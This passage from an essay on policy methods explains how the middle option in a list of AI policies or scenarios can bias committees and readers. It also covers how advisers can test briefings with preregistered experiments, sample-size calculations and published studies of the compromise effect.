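The committee should also agree on its criteria before it sees any policies. For AI, they might be how much harm a policy prevents, what it costs, how soon it could start and whether a later government could undo it. Otherwise, members can pick a favourite policy and then choose the criteria that support it. Members who already have a favourite can still do this when the criteria are agreed early. If all four criteria count equally, a halt's cost matters as much as the harm it prevents, even if a member thinks preventing a catastrophe matters far more than the other three combined. Members should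 therefore agree on the weights too, and check whether different weights would change the result.

As with scenarios, the staff should state who chose the policies and what they left out. A note under the committee's list might read, "Staff at the technology ministry chose these three from eleven. They left out voluntary promises because companies have already made them, and a permanent ban because no minister asked for one." Giving reasons lets readers dispute them. But naming a rejected policy puts it back in front of readers, and the judges' awards suggest that even a proposal nobody accepts can affect a decision. The note is still worth including, but members should see it after they have judged each policy alone.

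Another solution is to attach a condition, like the labour ministry's thresholds, to each policy, so that members no longer have to choose one. In October 2025, Anthropic published economic policy ideas sorted by how quickly AI might change the economy. It thought grants for training workers could be useful in nearly every scenario. Help for displaced workers and taxes on computing were meant for moderate acceleration, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI were meant for faster change. A reader could still go straight to the moderate group, but she would have to ignore the condition above it.

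The committee could treat its own policies in the same way. The conditions here are invented.

| Policy | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Now | They continue under the other two |
| Licensing | Auditors find that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon | Two years pass without such a finding |
| A halt | A company can't show that it could shut down its own model | Independent tests show that developers can control models of that size |

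A member who wants only audits and one who wants a halt might both accept this table, because each expects the evidence to prove her right. They will then argue about the conditions, and so about AI. But the table isn't neutral. Someone who thinks companies have already lost control of their models will see "audits now" as a refusal to act, and putting a halt in the last row makes it look like a distant possibility. The staff should state whether each condition has already been met, and who disagrees.

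### When the middle is where people agree

A politician may object that this overlooks the purpose of a middle option. Laws need majorities, and people who want different things can often agree only on something in between. In *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, Guthrie counts the compromise effect among the drawbacks of having more options in a negotiation, but a negotiator who needs a deal soon may welcome the effect.

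The objection is right about the middle of what people want, which can be far from the middle of the list. Suppose the committee has nine members. Two prefer audits, three prefer licensing and four prefer a halt, and each prefers policies closer to her favourite. A majority can agree on licensing. In pairwise votes, it beats audits by seven to two, because the members who want a halt support it, and it beats a halt by five to four.

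Now suppose the staff list voluntary promises, audits and licensing, and seven of the nine members prefer licensing. A chair who wants a quick agreement may still propose audits as the natural compromise because they are in the middle. Voting on the options in pairs would reveal the majority's preference in a few minutes. It would work less well if the policies differed in several ways at once, because there might be no policy that beats all the others.

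Besides winning votes, a compromise has to work. The committee might agree on a licensing system that lets companies train their models while they wait for a decision. Members who want licensing would accept it because it is called licensing, and members who want only audits would accept it because they know it wouldn't stop any training. But if a model becomes dangerous during training, the licensing decision would come too late to prevent that.

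## Testing a set of futures before publishing it

The labour official's advisers can test whether their briefing pushes people towards the middle option by giving different versions to similar groups of readers and comparing their decisions. They can't tell by rereading it themselves, because they already know what they meant.

### Writing down the right answer first

Before anyone sees the briefing, the advisers should write down what a careful reader would conclude from it. For the three retraining policies compared earlier, the conclusions might be that none of the scenarios is a forecast, that Policy P, which mostly involves waiting, does badly if progress is fast, and that Policy Q, with its standby contracts, is the best choice for anyone who gives fast progress a probability between about 14% and 67%. By this standard, a reader who chooses P has used the briefing well if they give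 fast progress a 5% chance, but not if they give it 30%.

Writing this down first, which researchers call *preregistration*, keeps the advisers from deciding afterwards that whatever readers did was what they wanted. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of support for science funding, the researchers registered four hypotheses and then divided 1,007 people into three groups. One group used AI to help write a personal story about delayed medical care. Another read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured. The third used the same AI tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which showed how much of any effect came from the writing. For the advisers, the equivalent of this third group would be one that reads a briefing of the same length without scenarios.

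Each reader should get a randomly chosen version, and the versions should differ only in their set of scenarios. Readers should then say which policy they would choose, why, and which future they planned for. They should estimate how likely each scenario is only after that, because asking earlier could make them treat the scenarios as forecasts. When asked which future they planned for, readers should be able to answer "several of them" or "none of these", which the expert panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress didn't allow. Whoever sorts the written reasons shouldn't know which version each reader saw.

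### Moving the range

The most informative test changes which scenario is in the middle without changing the descriptions. Suppose the advisers have four scenarios, called stalled, slow, fast and explosive. Half the readers see the first three and half see the last three, so slow is in the middle for the first group and fast is in the middle for the second. If, among readers who plan for either slow or fast, 60% choose slow in the first group but only 40% do in the second, readers tend to favor whichever scenario is in the middle.

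When readers have to give a number, the advisers can keep the lowest and highest scenarios fixed and change the medium one. Suppose the lowest scenario has 20,000 displaced workers and the highest has 600,000, while the medium one has 60,000 in one version and 250,000 in the other. If the average reader funds 90,000 places in the first version and 147,000 in the second, the number of funded places has risen by 30% of the increase in the medium scenario.

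Some of that movement may come from readers sensibly inferring something from the authors' choice of scenarios. The advisers can rule this out by truthfully telling readers that a random draw decided which scenarios they would see. Any movement that remains is hard to defend as inference, as with the basketball predictions that depended on a phone number. But a real briefing wouldn't include such a note, so the advisers should also run the test without it. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much readers infer from the authors' choice.

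### An experiment with five versions

In *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) asked 550 people to choose between gambles and lists of sure amounts. They changed the amount in the middle of a list but kept the highest and lowest the same. A typical screen offered a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, worth $55 on average, above seven rows of sure amounts from $57.00 down to $53.60. People marked the row where they would switch from the sure amount to the gamble.

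The first and last rows were the same for everyone, but the five rows between them differed across five versions. The amounts in those rows were evenly spaced in one version, bunched towards $57.00 in two, and bunched towards $53.60 in the other two. A person who always switched in the middle row would seem to enjoy risk when the amounts were bunched towards $57.00, because she would be turning down more than $55 for a gamble worth $55. She would seem to dislike risk when they were bunched towards $53.60.

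The researchers used the answers to estimate loss aversion, where a value of 1 means that people mind losing a dollar as much as they enjoy gaining one. When they ignored the position of the rows, as economists usually do, they got 1.75 in one of the extreme versions and 1.06 in the other, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. Each further dollar lost also seemed to hurt more than the last in one version and less in the other.

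Beauchamp and colleagues then added to their model a penalty for switching far from the middle row. With this correction, the estimates hardly varied between versions, and loss aversion for the whole sample was 1.31. The pull of the middle rows relative to the end rows was equivalent to 17–23% of the gamble's value.

None of the five versions was neutral, since even the evenly spaced list had a middle. The advisers' test has the same limit. It can show how far readers' choices shift with the middle of the list, but not what readers would have chosen without that influence. When the researchers told some people the average payoff of each gamble, neither their apparent appetite for risk nor their loss aversion changed. Advisers who plan to correct a misleading set with an accurate note should therefore test the note too.

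The 17–23% figure is not a forecast for AI scenarios. Participants went through 64 screens and may have got tired. Once they marked where they switched, the software filled in the other rows, which may have encouraged them to switch near the middle. Only one of the four parts offered a chance of real money, although the results held in that part too.

### How many readers a test needs

The number of readers depends mostly on the size of the effect the advisers want to detect. If the middle scenario's relative share is *p*₁ in one version and *p*₂ in the other, the number of usable answers needed for each version is roughly

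*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*). For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 384. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 388.

| Rise in relative share | Usable answers per version | Readers needed if a fifth of them pick the added scenario |
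|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | About 1,570 | About 1,960 |
| 50% to 60% | About 390 | About 490 |
| 50% to 72%, as with the cameras | About 76 | About 95 |

An answer is usable only if the reader picked one of the two scenarios being compared, so any version with an added scenario needs more readers.

The advisers should also report the absolute share. If a fifth of readers pick the added scenario and the middle one gets 60% of the remaining readers, its absolute share is 48%, slightly less than the 50% it had in the pair.

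The advisers should also be careful about declaring that a set has passed. With 390 usable answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way. If the test finds a difference of two points, the true difference could still be as large as nine. They should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, and recruit enough readers to rule out a shift of that size.

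### Testing with thirty officials

A ministry may have only thirty officials who will use the briefing. If fifteen read each version, the test has less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who choose a given policy. The share would have to rise to about 94% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The officials can provide more evidence if each sees both versions. Suppose they judge the same policy twice, some weeks apart, with half seeing each version first, and ten of the thirty change their answer. If nine of the ten changes follow the middle, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. An eight-to-two split or one more uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

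Officials may remember their first answer, so it can be better to use a different topic for each version. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) did this with 303 people, who each made three everyday decisions, one with a prediction from AI, one with a prediction from a human expert and one with neither. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people tried three ways of turning their views into a policy, in random order, each on an AI safety topic drawn from a list of six. The ministry could use retraining, benefits and schools as topics, as long as it pairs each topic with each version equally often.

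Reversing the order of the scenarios is another easy check. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people chose between two AI responses in ten situations, then repeated all ten in a different order with some of the options rearranged. An official who changes her choice when the options swap places probably had no firm preference. Reversing a set of three scenarios leaves the same one in the middle. If choices stay the same after the reversal but change when the range shifts, the scenario's position in the range is the cause, not its position on the page.

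Interviews can reveal misreadings that a questionnaire misses. The Government Office for Science describes how the health department adapted its 2026 scenarios and interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about them. The department asked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and risks each might bring. These are good questions, but the answers don't show how a reader would use the scenarios. An interviewer could add, "Which of these would you plan for, and what would you do if it didn't happen?"

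An adviser with little time can ask five colleagues that question. If half of all readers misread the set, there is only about a 3% chance that all five will read it correctly and the problem will go unnoticed. If one reader in ten misreads it, that chance rises to 59%.

Tests can also include larger groups of officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local American policymakers about AI in 2022 and again in 2023. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a study in which researchers emailed American state legislators about AI and measured how they engaged with the messages. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage. A ministry could email two versions of a summary to local councils and record which scenario they ask about. Asking about a scenario is an action, so it is better evidence than a survey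 answer, though it shows interest rather than a plan.

### What researchers have tested on AI futures

No published experiment appears to have varied the number or range of AI scenarios and measured what readers then planned for. In the closest one, summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied only a date. They assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a text predicting job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job losses or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three texts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change their policy preferences.

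According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 may have seemed implausibly early. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a shift of roughly eight percentage points in a yes-or-no answer but not a much smaller one. The result suggests that advisers who argue over which year to print may be overestimating how much the year affects public support for a policy. But each person saw only one date, so the experiment can't show how people choose among several dates.

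Other studies varied the kind of future or policy presented. Neuroscience News reports three University of Zurich experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased fear of it, but people remained more worried about present harms. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to evaluate proposals that put either safety or innovation first, relied on public or private governance, and operated nationally or internationally. People generally preferred safety, public governance and international rules. Each feature had only two values, so the design is good for learning what people want but can't measure whether they favor an option because it is in the middle. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026)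 examines this compromise effect in chatbot subscriptions, and predicts that users will prefer a plan with advertising to a limited free plan or a paid one.

The British government tested its first set of scenarios on the public. The Government Office for Science developed the scenarios in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) presents them and describes how the research company Thinks brought together 32 people in three places. Each person attended two workshops, and everyone discussed the same five scenarios.

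AI "Wild West" was third on the list and also in the middle for capability, with a score of 3 out of 5. Participants thought its risks outweighed its benefits. They preferred AI Disappoints, which came last on the list and had the lowest capability score. One participant explained that in this scenario "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

So these participants did not simply favour the middle, but this is weak evidence about planning because they were choosing the future they would most like to live in. GO-Science had also deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario, and told participants so, which made the one with the least capable AI the least frightening. Participants' preferences also differed from their expectations. They considered the job losses in AI Disrupts the Workforce inevitable, but disagreed about whether AI Disappoints was plausible.

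GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. The second workshop was useful because participants could review what the researchers had concluded from the first. But every participant saw the same set of scenarios, so the exercise couldn't show whether the set itself affected their views. If the researchers had left out "AI Disappoints" for some groups, they could have checked whether those groups preferred "Wild West", the scenario with the next-lowest capability.

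### Signs that readers have misread a set

The advisers can continue testing after publication by searching officials' later papers for the names of the scenarios and for phrases such as "base case" and "most likely".

| Sign | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Papers cite one scenario alone | Writers treat it as the forecast | Publish a table showing how each policy does in every scenario, and ask writers to cite the one where theirs fails |
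| "The base case" appears, though the authors never gave one | The layout or the word "baseline" suggests a forecast | Print "none of these is a forecast" beside the scenarios, or publish a real forecast and label it |
| Papers give the median date without its interval | The date is easier to copy than the range | Supply a ready-made sentence with two dates and their probabilities |
| Readers explain their choice with "balanced" or "reasonable" | They are judging a policy by its place on the list | Have them compare the policies in pairs first |
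| Nobody mentions the fast scenario | It looks extreme, or combines fast progress with something readers reject | Add a second fast scenario that separates the two |

A paper can reasonably cite only one scenario. Someone writing about school leavers, for example, has good reason to focus on Slow Burn, in which AI mainly affects junior jobs. But the advisers should check whether the paper's conclusion would hold in the other scenarios. They should also look at what outsiders write about the scenarios, since some accounts of the Bank of England's three scenarios described only the middle one in detail.

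The health department's work could help show whether a future's position in a set affects how often papers cite it. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Transformation Economy is fourth of five in the original set but second of three in the health department's. If health papers mostly cite Transformation Economy while other departments cite Augmented Growth, position may be part of the reason. That pattern wouldn't prove it, because the health department may have its own reasons to worry about mass displacement.

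After making a repair, the advisers should test it on new readers, because the first group will remember the old version. They should also go back to the answers they wrote down at the start. A new label might halve the number of readers who say they planned for the medium scenario, but if just as many still choose Policy P while giving fast progress a 30% chance, the repair has changed only how readers describe their decision.
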